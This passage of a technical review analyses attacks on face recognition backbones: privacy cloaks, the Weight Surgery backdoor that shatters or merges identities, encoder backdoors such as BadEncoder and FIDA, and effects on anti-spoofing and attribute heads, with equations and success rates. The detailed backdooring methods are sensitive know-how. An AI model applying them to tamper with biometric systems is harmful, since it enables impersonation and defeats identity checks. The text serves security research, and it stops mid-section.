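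The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only on its surrogate model. Version 1.0, from April 2021, caused errors on every test photograph with its new surrogate and transferred to three older models. Version 1.0 failed against MagFace and against a face recognition model that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made by fine-tuning CLIP, a general-purpose image model from OpenAI. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against the fine-tuned CLIP model.

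Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that cloaks will fail as recognition technology improves. The dates only partly support this. MagFace appeared a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey, so the cloaks failed against different models as much as against later ones. The researchers' object recognition test gives clearer evidence about the effect of time. They computed adversarial images on a group of leading classifiers from 2015. The images fooled other classifiers of that period but had almost no effect on much newer ones.

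Adversarial images can fool CLIP, and the researchers expect that a cloak could be designed to work against all the models they tested. But a new cloak can't protect photographs that a company has already copied. When all of a person's photographs were cloaked with Fawkes version 1.0, the error rate on that version's own surrogate model was 100%. It fell to 6% when half the photographs were cloaked with the earlier, first version instead. A single uncloaked photograph can also greatly reduce the protection.

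A company can use the public cloaking tools to cloak a set of other people's faces and fine-tune its backbone to recognise them, without waiting for a better model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with one model on which the cloaks had caused error rates of 55% to 77%. Afterwards, the system made no more errors on people who used a cloak than on the average person.

Someone who alters their appearance in front of a camera has an advantage over a cloak's user, because the operator has to choose a model first and the attacker can then adapt to it.

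## What happens when the backbone itself is altered?

Most of the attacks described so far alter an image and leave the network unchanged. An attacker who can change the backbone's weights can make it turn an ordinary photograph into the wrong embedding, so the person in front of the camera needs no glasses, mask or faint noise.

The main example is Weight Surgery, the attack in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*. Zehavi and colleagues designed it for an attacker who downloads a public face recognition model, edits it and uploads it again as an improved version. The attacker needs only the model's weights and some photographs of the people the attack should affect, and doesn't have to know the threshold or whom the operator will enrol. A short matrix calculation gives the new weights, so the attacker doesn't train anything.

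### An edit to the last layer

Most backbones end in a linear layer, which multiplies the previous layer's output y by a matrix of weights A, distinct from the classification head's matrix W. The result, z = Ay, is the embedding before it is scaled to length 1. A nonlinear step rarely follows. The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which would confine an embedding of 512 numbers to 1/2⁵¹² of the possible directions.

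Weight Surgery replaces A with PA, where P is a projection that removes one direction from every embedding. If m is a vector of length 1 in that direction and I is the identity matrix, then

$$P = I - mm^{T}, \qquad z' = PAy = z - (m\cdot z)\,m.$$

PA is the same size as A, so the attacker doesn't have to add a layer or otherwise change the architecture. Developers often retrain only the last layer of a public model, so a file that differs from the original only in that layer looks like an ordinary fine-tuned copy. The edit also lowers the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions it can produce. A defender could check for this, but Zehavi and colleagues added a way to hide the drop in rank in a 2024 revision of their paper.

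Weight Surgery attacks the backbone, though it is easily mistaken for an attack on the classification head because it edits only a single final matrix, A. This matrix produces the embedding and is part of every deployed copy, whereas the operator discards the head's matrix, W, after training. This is why Weight Surgery works in open-set systems, where the backdoors that Voth and colleagues planted through a classifier mostly failed.

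### Shattering one person

Shattering makes the system treat photographs of one person as photographs of different people. The attacker averages the embeddings of that person's photographs and uses the direction of the average as m.

Suppose the embeddings of two photographs of the person each have a cosine of 0.85 with m. Each embedding is 0.85m plus a remainder perpendicular to m, with length √(1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.53. If the remainders are unrelated, they are almost perpendicular to each other in 512 dimensions, and the cosine between the two embeddings is 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72. The projection deletes the shared part and leaves the remainders, so the cosine falls to about 0. The squared distance rises from 0.56 to 2, well above the threshold of 1.1 from the FaceNet illustration.

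On a globe, the person's photographs would be points clustered around the North Pole. Flattening the globe onto the plane of the equator leaves these points lying in every direction from the centre, but it hardly changes a cluster near the equator.

The same geometry gives the effect on everyone else. For two embeddings of length 1 that have the same component s along m, the cosine after the projection satisfies

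$$1-\cos' = \frac{1-\cos}{1-s^2}.$$

For the shattered person, s is 0.85 and the right-hand side is 0.2775/0.2775 = 1, so the new cosine is 0. For random vectors in 512 dimensions, s² averages 1/512, so 1 − cos grows by only about one part in 512. The cosine between two photographs of an unrelated person would fall from 0.7225 to about 0.7220.

People who resemble the target lose more of the similarity between their own photographs. For example, if someone's mean direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the target's, and their photographs are as tightly grouped as the target's, each photograph has a component of about 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 along m. The cosine between two of their photographs falls from 0.72 to 0.66, so they would still match at most thresholds.

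The attacker needs a good estimate of the mean, but not a perfect one. If the attacker in this example used the embedding of a single photograph as m, the cosine between two new photographs of the target would fall from 0.72 to 0.42. With the average embedding of ten photographs, it would fall to about 0.09.

### Merging two people

Merging makes the system accept photographs of two different people as the same person. The attacker computes each person's mean direction, scales both to length 1, and removes the direction of the difference between them.

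Suppose the two means are perpendicular, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their difference is (1, −1). Removing that direction moves both means to (0.5, 0.5), so the two groups of photographs are centered on the same point. Other people's groups stay roughly where they were, for the same reason as before.

The merged group is wider than either of the original groups. The projection shortens the part that photographs of one person share, from 0.85 to 0.85 × 0.71 ≈ 0.60, but leaves the remainders at 0.53. Differences between photographs therefore make up a larger part of each embedding. Within the merged group, the cosine between two photographs is

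$$\frac{0.60^2}{0.60^2+0.53^2} \approx 0.57,$$

whether they show the same person or one of each. Two photographs of different people have gone from a cosine of about 0 to 0.57, which would pass a threshold of 0.45. But two photographs of the same person have dropped from 0.72 to 0.57, and neither pair would pass a threshold of 0.60. Zehavi and colleagues calculate that the squared distance within each group doubles if the original groups are very narrow. In this example, with wider groups, it grows by about 57%.

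To correct this, they use the same matrix to stretch the embedding space along the direction of the merged mean. If the means are perpendicular, the stretch factor is √2. In the example, this brings the shared part back up from 0.60 to 0.85 and the cosine to 0.72. A larger factor would narrow the merged group further but distort other people's embeddings more.

### Results on FaceNet

Zehavi and colleagues tested a popular open-source version of FaceNet that produces embeddings of 512 numbers and comes with two sets of weights, one trained on VGGFace2 and one on CASIA-WebFace. In each setting they ran 100 attacks on randomly chosen people or pairs of people. They used 90% of each target's photographs to compute the projection and the rest to measure success.

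They measured ordinary accuracy on 6,000 pairs from LFW and 6,000 from SLLFW, a harder version that replaces LFW's different-person pairs with pairs of people who look alike. For shattering, the table gives the share of same-person pairs that the system rejected. For merging, it pairs one photograph of each target and gives the share of these pairs that the system accepted.

| Training data | Test set | Accuracy before the attack | Shattering succeeded | Merging succeeded |
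|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% | 97.41% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% | 97.67% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% | 99.48% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% | 99.53% | 67.52% |

A single backdoor never reduced ordinary accuracy by more than 0.19 percentage points, and in some cases accuracy rose slightly.

The targets' photographs came from a separate collection in every setting. The test set therefore affected the success rates mainly through the threshold, which the researchers chose to maximise accuracy on that set. Telling lookalikes apart requires a stricter threshold, which helps shattering and hinders merging. Some of the shattering success on SLLFW is not due to the attack, because an unaltered model with a strict threshold already rejects some genuine pairs. Zehavi and colleagues did not report results at fixed false acceptance rates, so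 it is hard to predict how well merging would work at a border gate that allows one false acceptance in 100,000.

Merging doesn't seem to require that the two people look similar. Zehavi and colleagues merged Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson and three other very different pairs of celebrities, and succeeded on 98.14% to 98.47% of photograph pairs, better than the average for random pairs with the same weights and threshold. Nothing in the geometry should make dissimilar faces harder to merge, because a projection can bring any two directions together.

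Several backdoors can also coexist in one model. The researchers applied the shattering attack to ten celebrities one after another, computing each projection on the model that already contained the earlier ones. Each success rate stayed above 96% and was at most 1.01 percentage points lower than when that person was the only target. Different attackers could therefore add backdoors to the same model without knowing about each other. Backdoors installed through training are less durable because later training can overwrite them.

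The ten shatterings lowered ordinary accuracy from 99.35% to 98.87%, which raised the error rate by nearly three quarters, from 0.65% to 1.13%. Removing ten directions also removes every combination of them, so anyone whose embedding lies close to such a combination becomes harder to recognise. Installing the four celebrity mergers together reduced accuracy to 98.98%.

### What every later head loses

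Zehavi and colleagues tested the edit only on pair verification, but gallery search and clustering use the same distances, so it should affect them too. The projection sets the component along m to zero for every image. Two images whose original embeddings differ only along m therefore get identical embeddings, and no head, even a retrained one, can tell them apart.

A classification head can still use whatever remains after the projection. How much this helps depends on the head, though this conclusion comes from reasoning rather than experiment.

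A gallery with many photographs per person could partly undo a shattering. In the first row of the table, about 2.6% of the target's pairs still matched. If each gallery photograph of the target had an independent 2.6% chance of matching a new photograph, at least one would match 23% of the time in a gallery with ten photographs of the target, and 73% of the time with 50. Real photographs aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but hiding a person from a large gallery is clearly harder than breaking a single comparison. Storing one average embedding per person would not help in the same way, because the average of many unrelated remainders has a cosine near 0 with a new remainder.

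The system scales the short remainder back up to length 1, which also complicates search. In the worked example, this multiplies the target's cosine with an unrelated person by 1/0.53 ≈ 1.9, so a chance cosine of 0.25 becomes 0.47. The target might then match a stranger at a threshold of 0.45.

After a merger, clustering would probably put both people's photographs in one group. Search would often confuse the two, but it might still rank the right person first if the remainders contain something characteristic of each person. A new classifier would often confuse them too, but the projection makes only the means of the two sets of photographs identical, and a flexible head with plenty of training images could exploit any remaining difference.

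### A clue in the vector's length

A head that receives embeddings before the system scales them could also learn to associate unusually short vectors with the shattered person. In the worked example, the projection shortens that person's embeddings from length 1 to about 0.53, while an unrelated person's embeddings lose only about a thousandth of their length. The head would need other information to tell two shattered people apart, and it might confuse them with people in poor photographs, because image quality also affects embedding length in many backbones.

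Merging leaves a weaker clue. It shortens the two people's embeddings to a length of about 0.80, but adding the stretch restores their length to 1. The usual comparison rule can't detect this change because it scales embeddings to the same length before comparing them. The FaceNet experiments used that rule, so they don't show whether a head that is sensitive to length would have caught the attack.

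### Where the edit stops having an effect

The argument about lost information applies only to heads that read the final embedding. The layers before A are unchanged, and y still contains what the projection removes from z. A developer who retrained the last layer on their own photographs might therefore restore some of the missing direction without knowing it was missing. Zehavi and colleagues did not test this.

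An operator who replaces a clean model with the edited one may keep a gallery of old embeddings. The projection barely changes most people's embeddings, so their old ones would still match. In the worked example, the shattered person would remain hidden, since their new embedding is only a remainder and has a cosine near 0 with the old one. Merging would work less well, because a new photograph of one person would have a cosine of about 0.51 with an old embedding of the other, even with the stretch, compared with 0.72 if the edited model had produced both embeddings.

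Weight Surgery edits the last layer of a backbone, so the attack spreads when the edited file is copied. Every product that uses the file contains the backdoor, whichever heads its developers add. Unlike an adversarial image, which can transfer to a separately trained backbone, Weight Surgery doesn't transfer, because the attacker hasn't edited the other backbone's last layer.

### Random changes to the first layer

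An earlier attack, described by Dumford and Scheirer (2018) in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, altered the other end of the backbone. In this attack, an intruder has broken into a computer that runs a face recognition system and wants the system to accept their own unaltered face as that of an enrolled user, while everyone else gets the usual results.

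The intruder searches for the new weights instead of calculating them. The method picks a random subset of the weights in one layer, adds random amounts to them, and tests the altered network on a set of photographs. It repeats this many times, keeps the version that most often accepts the impostor without losing more than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on other inputs, and then alters another subset of that version's weights.

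Dumford and Scheirer used a ResNet-50 trained on VGGFace2, without its classification layers. The system compared each new embedding with the average embedding of 100 photographs of the claimed person. To save time, they always altered 1% of the weights in the first convolutional layer. They chose that layer because it had given the best results in a trial on a small network for handwritten digits. They tested 150 pairs of impostor and target, with 300 to 400 attempts per pair. A couple of hundred attempts took 12 to 18 hours on graphics cards because each altered network had to process about 10,000 images.

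For 38% of the pairs, the search found a network that accepted the impostor more than 15% of the time. For 15% of the pairs, it found one that accepted the impostor at least 40% of the time, which Dumford and Scheirer count as a success. A few networks had an acceptance rate of about 75%.

Zehavi and colleagues cite the 2020 version for this method's average success rate of about 37%, and compare it with their own 94.82% for merging. The 37% can't be an average over all 150 pairs in the 2018 version. Even if every successful pair had reached 75%, every other pair above the 15% mark 40%, and all the rest 15%, the average would be only about 30%. The 37% may cover only the better pairs, or the 2020 version may report different results.

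The two systems also differ in architecture, enrolment and quality. Dumford and Scheirer's unaltered system was only 88.7% accurate on its own test, while FaceNet reached 99.35% on LFW, so the exact size of the gap between the attacks means little. But the difference in method is large enough to explain why Weight Surgery would do better. A change to the first layer alters the low-level features of every face, and the attacker has to search by trial and error for one that brings two people's embeddings together. At the last layer, the attacker can calculate the direction that separates the embeddings and remove it.

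The random search has one advantage for the attacker. It alters how the network processes an image from the start, so every later layer receives altered features, whereas Weight Surgery leaves the earlier layers intact. It is an open question whether a developer could recover the correct identities from the later layers of Dumford and Scheirer's networks.

### Repeats and newer backbones

The best independent check so far is *Identifying Weight Surgery Attacks in Siamese Networks* (2026), a work-in-progress paper by Khan, Smith and Kulkarni that is mainly about a method for detecting the attack. They applied Weight Surgery to FaceNet with the VGGFace2 weights and LFW, the same setting as the first row of the table. They made 1,000 models with one merged pair each and 1,000 with four shattered people each. In the examples they plot, distances between merged people overlapped strongly with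 ordinary same-person distances, but distances between photographs of a shattered person overlapped only partly with ordinary different-person distances.

Khan and colleagues then increased the number of targets beyond Zehavi and colleagues' ten. Merging 40 pairs reduced ordinary accuracy from 99.8% to 89.8%, while shattering 40 people reduced it by about 3% at most. Both edits remove 40 directions, so the number of directions alone can't explain the difference. If Khan and colleagues followed the full merging method, the repeated stretching may have contributed, since it also pulls other people's embeddings towards the merged directions.

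Shattering had a different limit. When 57 people were shattered in the same model, photographs of the same target began to match again. An attacker who wants to remain unnoticed therefore has reason to choose only a few targets, and Zehavi and colleagues also found the attack most accurate when there were few.

The replication also supports the point about earlier layers. In FaceNet's last nonlinear layer, which comes before the edited matrix, distances still separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs with 99% accuracy. Distances in that layer still distinguished merged people from each other and still matched images of a shattered person. Khan and colleagues describe the edited layer as separate from the backbone, although its output is the embedding.

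FaceNet dates from 2015, and newer backbones may respond differently. In *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025) found that Weight Surgery works less well on several leading pretrained systems, whose embeddings lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace of the embedding space. Bowditch and colleagues call this a weak defence because they also propose a way for the attacker to overcome it.

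The earlier arithmetic suggests one reason why the subspace could matter. If embeddings effectively use only 50 of 512 dimensions, then on average 1/50 of a random embedding's squared length lies along any given direction in the subspace, compared with 1/512 if they used all the dimensions. Each projection then does about ten times as much damage to other people's embeddings. Unrelated remainders also overlap more, with typical cosines of about 0.14 instead of 0.04, although that alone would not prevent shattering at the thresholds used here.

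Backbones trained with ArcFace usually end in a linear layer too, as do many transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. An attacker can therefore make the same edit to them, but the FaceNet success rates may not carry over. Only Bowditch and colleagues seem to have published a test of Weight Surgery on an ArcFace-type or transformer backbone in 2025 or 2026.

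## Do embedding attacks reach tasks other than recognising a face?

A backbone can also serve heads that estimate a person's age, recognise an expression or check that a live person is in front of the camera. An attack on face recognition may disturb these heads as a side effect, or an attacker may deliberately target them through the backbone. Deliberate attacks have worked very well in experiments. In 2026, backdoored face encoders made classifiers for race, emotion and age give the attacker's chosen answer for more than 97% of faces with a trigger. There is much less evidence about side effects, which seem to depend heavily on which heads share the backbone.

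### When an identity attack changes other answers

Every head receives only the embedding, so if an attack gives a 25-year-old man exactly the same embedding as a 60-year-old colleague, he also gets the same age estimate as the colleague. With a looser match, or with dodging, the effect on another head depends on the direction in which the embedding moves.

Take a linear head with the score w · z, where w has length 1. An attack that moves the embedding by Δ changes this score by w · Δ. Suppose Δ lies entirely within the directions that separate people, and let c be the length of the part of w that lies within them. Then

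$$|w\cdot\Delta| \le c\,\|\Delta\|.$$

If the embedding moves by 1.2, the score can change by at most 0.12 when c is 0.1 and at most 1.08 when c is 0.9. An identity attack could therefore leave another task intact if the two tasks use different directions.

George and colleagues at the identity company Persona studied this separation in the four general-purpose image encoders mentioned earlier. To find the identity directions, they averaged the embeddings of each of 320 people and took the directions along which these averages varied most. They then removed these directions with a projection, as Weight Surgery does with a single direction.

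To measure how much identity information remained, the researchers trained a linear verifier on images of some people and tested it on images of others. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that the verifier accepted after training on 16 images per person, at a false acceptance rate of about 1 in 10,000. CLIP was trained on captioned images, DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and SSCD detects copied images.

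| Encoder | CelebA, before | CelebA, after | VGGFace2, before | VGGFace2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| DINOv3 | 6.8% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| CLIP | 19.8% | 13.0% | 14.1% | 2.3% |
| SSCD | 9.8% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| ArcFace | 94.0% | not tested | 79.6% | not tested |

After projection, CLIP still accepts 13.0% of same-person pairs, far more than the 0.01% that a verifier would accept by guessing at this setting. George and colleagues nevertheless describe the results after projection as near chance. The CelebA figures are also imprecise, because about 6,400 different-person pairs are too few to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000.

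Other information survived the projection well. Besides the linear classifiers described earlier, the researchers tested a nearest-neighbour rule for recognising objects. It kept 97.3% to 100.1% of its original accuracy with three of the encoders and 85.4% with SSCD, even though the projection removed between a third and a half of each encoder's dimensions.

They also argue that the identity directions are nearly the same in both datasets, because the best-aligned directions had a cosine above 0.99. This is weak evidence, since two random subspaces of these sizes would contain a pair of directions with a cosine of about 0.94 or more. A projection computed on one dataset also reduced the match rate on the other in seven of eight cases, which is stronger evidence.

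These results support a separation between identity and objects, but they are weaker evidence about other facial tasks. A person's average embedding contains whatever stays constant across their photographs, which probably includes features related to sex and ethnicity. Removing the directions that separate these averages should therefore harm classifiers for those attributes too. It should do less harm to a classifier for expression, which changes from one photograph to the next. George and colleagues did not test either kind of classifier, and they did not apply the projection to ArcFace, where identity makes up much more of the embedding.

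Even if the embedding cleanly separated identity from the information other tasks use, an identity attack could still affect those tasks. The attacker changes pixels, and a pixel change that moves the embedding in an identity direction usually moves it in other directions too, and the attack's objective doesn't penalise the extra movement.

### Measured side effects on a shared backbone

*Exposing Fine-Grained Adversarial Vulnerability of Face Anti-Spoofing Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) directly measures how an attack on one head affects another. Its model has a ResNet-18 backbone and six outputs. The main output classifies a face as live or a spoof, and the others predict facial attributes, the type of spoof, the lighting, a depth map and a reflection map. The researchers attacked one output at a time with a one-step gradient attack and counted how often the live-or-spoof decision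 became wrong.

| Output attacked | Live-or-spoof decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Live or spoof | 65.78% |
| Lighting | 64.75% |
| Type of spoof | 64.55% |
| Facial attributes | 63.41% |
| Depth map | 0.41% |
| Reflection map | 0.01% |

Attacking the facial attributes disrupted the live-or-spoof decision almost as often as attacking that decision directly, while attacking the depth map had almost no effect. This difference comes from the direction of the pixel changes rather than their size, because a one-step attack moves practically every pixel by the full allowance whichever output it targets.

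Yang and colleagues also ran a version of the depth-map attack that used an extra module to compute the gradient, and it succeeded 66.94% of the time. But they had trained this module to shift the live-or-spoof decision, so the higher rate is no longer a side effect of attacking depth.

Side effects can also be one-sided. When the researchers attacked the live-or-spoof decision on the same type of backbone, the facial attributes changed by only 0.20 and the depth map by 0.10, compared with 6.60 for lighting and 13.60 for the reflection map. These figures are the squared error divided by the length of the output. The side effects also depended on the backbone. With DenseNet, none of the five other outputs changed by more than 1.80, while with VGG the lighting output changed by 12.80.

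The experiment shows that attacking one facial task can badly disrupt another on the same backbone. It does not show that an attack on identity recognition would do so, because none of these heads recognises identity.

### Using facial attributes to strengthen an identity attack

Face recognition and attribute recognition have enough in common for an attacker to use one against the other. Li, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Sibling-Attack*, computed impersonation images on a surrogate with a shared encoder and two branches, one for identity and one for attributes such as the shape of the eyes or nose. If f is a branch's output, a the altered image and t the target's photograph, the attack lowers

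$$\lambda_1\big[1-\cos(f_{\text{id}}(a),f_{\text{id}}(t))\big] + \lambda_2\big[1-\cos(f_{\text{attr}}(a),f_{\text{attr}}(t))\big].$$

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each task. In practice, the attack alternates between the branches, because their gradients often point in different directions. It also combines gradients from several recent steps to stop the image from moving back and forth.

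Li and colleagues first compared possible partner tasks by testing the attack images on two recognition models that the attacker had not used. Images computed with attribute recognition succeeded 93.0% to 97.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% to 85.1% for face parsing, which labels regions such as the hair and mouth, and 52.0% to 78.6% for landmark detection. Images computed with a second recognition model as the partner succeeded 73.4% to 78.2% of the time.

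However, the second recognition model was a weak comparison. Its figures match those for IR152, the main surrogate, combined with FaceNet, and FaceNet alone succeeded only 1.3% of the time against one of the targets. The next table gives success rates for 1,000 LFW pairs and separates the effects of the surrogates from those of the optimisation.

| Surrogate | IR50 | ResNet101 | Face++ | Microsoft |
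|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 recognition model | 76.5% | 79.3% | 43.4% | 13.1% |
| IR152 and FaceNet | 75.8% | 78.2% | 46.7% | 19.1% |
| IR152 and IRSE50, another recognition model | 89.3% | 89.7% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Recognition and attributes, losses averaged | 80.9% | 92.2% | 69.8% | 37.2% |
| The same with a shared encoder | 97.6% | 96.8% | 77.4% | 45.4% |
| Full Sibling-Attack | 98.7% | 98.6% | 96.1% | 59.3% |

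With simple averaging, adding the attribute task was not clearly better than adding the recognition model IRSE50. It helped more against Face++, slightly more against ResNet101 and Microsoft, and less against IR50. Most of the improvement came from sharing the encoder and from the way the attack combined the gradients. Li and colleagues did not apply all of these changes to a pair of recognition models, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the attribute task.

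The attack also changed pixel values by up to 40 on the 0 to 255 scale, four times the limit in Zhong and Deng's experiments. Its success rates against commercial services, which date from 2023, are therefore not comparable with Zhong and Deng's.

Li and colleagues also tested their joint attack on a separate attribute model, where it changed predictions 6% to 9% more than an attack computed on attributes alone. This is further evidence that the tasks share some features. But the joint attack targeted both identity and attributes, so the result doesn't show how much an attack on identity alone would change the attribute predictions.

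### When recognition and anti-spoofing use separate networks

The anti-spoofing model at the office door is a separate network, so matching the target's embedding doesn't get an attacker past it. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that attacks that fool a recognition model may fail on a complete system, because anti-spoofing can detect many of the altered images.

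Zhou and colleagues propose attacking the face recognition and anti-spoofing networks with the same image. Their objective combines impersonation with evading anti-spoofing, and reduces differences in style between altered images and photographs of live faces. They report better results than earlier attacks in the black-box setting. Because the attack explicitly targets anti-spoofing, its success is not evidence that identity attacks transfer to that task by themselves.

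### A backdoor that new classifiers inherit

An attacker who can alter the backbone can attack several tasks at once. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) showed how to plant a backdoor in an image encoder so that new classifiers trained on it would inherit the backdoor. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image, and supplies at least one reference image from the class that the classifier should assign to images with the trigger.

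Let F be the clean encoder and F′ the altered one, x an ordinary image, T(x) the same image with the trigger, and r the reference image. If s is the cosine similarity, fine-tuning lowers the average of

$$-s(F'(T(x)),F'(r)) - s(F'(r),F(r)) - s(F'(x),F(x)).$$

The first term moves triggered images towards the reference. The second keeps the reference close to its original embedding, so that a new classifier is likely to recognise it correctly. The third preserves the embeddings of ordinary images. A classifier that gives the reference image the intended label will usually give triggered images that label too, even though the attacker never touches the classifier or its training data.

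Jia and colleagues tested the method on small images. They used an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, with a reference image of the chosen class and a separate classifier for each task. The backdoor succeeded on 98.64% of triggered images for traffic signs, 99.14% for house numbers and 99.73% for STL10, a set of object photographs. With a clean encoder, the classifiers gave the chosen answer for 2.79%, 37.53% and 10.38% of triggered images. The baseline for house numbers was high because the chosen digit was also the most common one.

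The attack's success depended heavily on the reference image. Three pictures of a truck, each used alone, gave success rates of 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. The classifier had misidentified the second and third trucks, so it gave the triggered images the same wrong labels. Using all three pictures together gave a success rate of 99.24%.

The same encoder could also carry backdoors for several tasks, each with its own trigger. Attacks succeeded 93.35% of the time on traffic signs and 100% of the time on both house numbers and object photographs. The method also worked on CLIP when the classifier used text descriptions instead of training images. In that setting, 99.96% of object photographs with the trigger received the chosen label, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.60% to 92.80%.

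### FIDA on race, emotion and age

FIDA, the 2026 attack by Chen et al., applies this idea to faces. The encoder is self-supervised, meaning it learns from unlabelled images. In the main experiments, it was a ResNet-18 trained to give similar embeddings to differently cropped, coloured and blurred versions of the same photograph. The photographs came from WIKI_CROP, a collection from IMDb and Wikipedia, or from FairFace, which is balanced across seven racial groups.

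The attacker then fine-tuned the encoder with about 25,000 face images and ten reference images. The usual trigger was a pair of thick, dark eyebrows, which software drew to fit each face. FIDA uses the same three loss terms as BadEncoder and adds a fourth that helps the backdoor evade several detectors.

To simulate a victim, the researchers froze the altered encoder and trained a small classifier on clean, labelled photographs for each task. They used UTKFace for race and age, and RAF-DB for emotion. The table shows accuracy on ordinary photographs for classifiers built on the clean and altered encoders, and the share of triggered faces that received the chosen label.

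| Encoder's training data | Task | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, altered encoder | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIKI_CROP | Race | 76.29% | 76.92% | 99.82% |
| WIKI_CROP | Emotion | 66.23% | 66.72% | 99.10% |
| WIKI_CROP | Age | 63.56% | 62.33% | 99.87% |
| FairFace | Race | 79.73% | 76.46% | 99.41% |
| FairFace | Emotion | 71.47% | 65.48% | 97.47% |
| FairFace | Age | 65.73% | 65.12% | 99.29% |

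The attack usually reduced accuracy on faces without the trigger only slightly, but the emotion classifier lost six percentage points with the FairFace encoder. Some triggered faces might already belong to the attacker's chosen class, which could inflate the success rate. Chen et al. checked this for race with the WIKI_CROP encoder by counting only faces from other classes, and the rate was still 99.62%.

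In the same WIKI_CROP-to-UTKFace test on other backbones, the attack succeeded 99.82% of the time with ResNet-18, 92.61% with ResNet-34 and 84.71% with VGG-16. Accuracy on ordinary faces also fell, to 73.95% with ResNet-34 and 67.05% with VGG-16. The attacker had to alter each backbone separately, so these results show that the method works on several architectures, but not that a backdoor can pass from one backbone to another.

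The success rate also varied with the trigger. On ResNet-18, it was 98.71% for red lips, 96.07% for glasses and 81.86% for a beard. Software added all of these to the images, and strong blur or JPEG compression greatly reduced the success of the eyebrow trigger. Real make-up or glasses in front of a camera could therefore give different results.

Chen et al. also compared FIDA with BadEncoder and two later backdoor attacks on encoders, DRUPE and GhostEncoder. With the WIKI_CROP encoder and UTKFace, BadEncoder succeeded 92.58% of the time, DRUPE 97.09% and GhostEncoder 61.84%. DRUPE reduced ordinary accuracy to 65.64%, while BadEncoder and GhostEncoder kept it at 74.27% and 76.52%. BadEncoder's basic idea therefore worked on faces without FIDA's changes.

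### What the attacker has to know about the task

Chen et al. assume that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's task, classifier or training data, but the attacker still supplies reference images that represent the target attribute. For example, to make a race classifier output "White", the attacker needs reference faces that the classifier will label that way.

The attacker could make triggered faces resemble the reference faces without knowing the task. New classifiers would then tend to give all triggered faces the same answer, but the attacker would need some idea of what the classifiers would predict to choose that answer. Using ten smiling White men in their thirties as the reference faces might control the answers for race, emotion and age together. Ten people who shared only their race would give less control over emotion and age.

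FIDA's results don't show that one altered encoder controlled all three tasks. In a later experiment, Chen et al. refer to four encoders for two training datasets and two test datasets, which suggests that they made a separate one for each combination. Jia and colleagues explicitly assume that a BadEncoder attacker selects the tasks in advance. Both attacks can work without the victim's data and classifier, but the attacker still has to make a guess about the task to choose the classifier's answer.

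### Face search with the altered encoder

Chen et al. also tested their encoder on gallery search, which needs no new classifier. They used about 91 people, 1% of those in VGGFace2, and ranked gallery images by their cosine similarity to a query. They counted the attack as successful if a face from the chosen demographic group appeared among the top results.

Adding the trigger put a face from that group first in 55.83% of searches with the altered encoder, compared with 11.67% with the clean one. The share of searches with such a face in the top five rose from 48.67% to 93.50%. On ordinary images, the altered encoder ranked the right person first in 43.88% of cases, down from 50.88% with the clean encoder.

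The backdoor therefore affects the comparison of embeddings as well as trained classifiers. But returning someone from a chosen group is much easier than returning a chosen person, so the experiment does not test impersonation. The clean encoder also recognises faces poorly, since it ranked the right person first only about half the time in a small gallery. ArcFace and similar backbones learn to separate individuals much more sharply, and a backdoor aimed at a demographic group might behave differently on them.

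### Beyond faces

Many systems outside face recognition compare embeddings. Person re-identification matches pictures of the same pedestrian from different cameras, image search finds the pictures closest to a query, and signature verification can compare a new signature with those on file. The objective for an embedding-level attack contains a backbone, two inputs and a distance, but nothing specific to faces, so an attacker can use the same method on these systems by replacing the backbone and the images.

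An altered face photograph won't carry over in the same way, because a signature verifier takes signatures as input. The input also affects which changes are practical. A printed pattern can cover a large area of a pedestrian's clothes, but it has to work at different distances and angles. A scanned signature is mostly blank paper, and converting the scan to pure black and white could remove faint noise before it reaches the backbone.

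The closest measured example is an iris classifier that Wang and colleagues attacked alongside their face classifier. They computed new altered images for the iris classifier, so they showed that the method carried over from faces to irises, not that the altered face images did.

The experiment in which privacy cloaks failed against a fine-tuned CLIP model comes closer to testing the same altered input on a different kind of encoder. But the task was still face recognition, so the failure came from the change of backbone.

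The main recent evidence on attacking general image encoders without knowing the task comes from the 2025 backbone attack by Arakelyan and colleagues. This attack needs no reference image because any wrong answer counts as success. An attacker who wants a specific answer needs an example of the intended class, as in BadEncoder, or other information about how the new head will divide the embedding space.

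## When is another part the better target, and which defences protect which part?

In tests on complete face recognition systems, Le Roux and colleagues found that a backdoor in the face detector could work better than one in the backbone. An attacker can also corrupt the gallery of stored embeddings without changing any network. These attacks need different defences, because a check that protects one part can leave another exposed.

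### A backdoor anywhere in the system

Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two anti-spoofing models and five backbones into 20 systems and tried 15 attack scenarios, with at most one backdoored network per system. In most of the attacks, an insider enrols while wearing a trigger, and anyone who later wears the same trigger matches the insider's record. Any number of people can then pass as one identity, but they can't choose whom to impersonate. Backdoors meant to match ordinary enrolled people, without an insider, succeeded at most 15.2% of the time, even on the backbone alone.

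To succeed, a triggered face has to get through every stage, so the researchers multiplied three rates:

$$\text{survival rate} = D \times S \times M.$$

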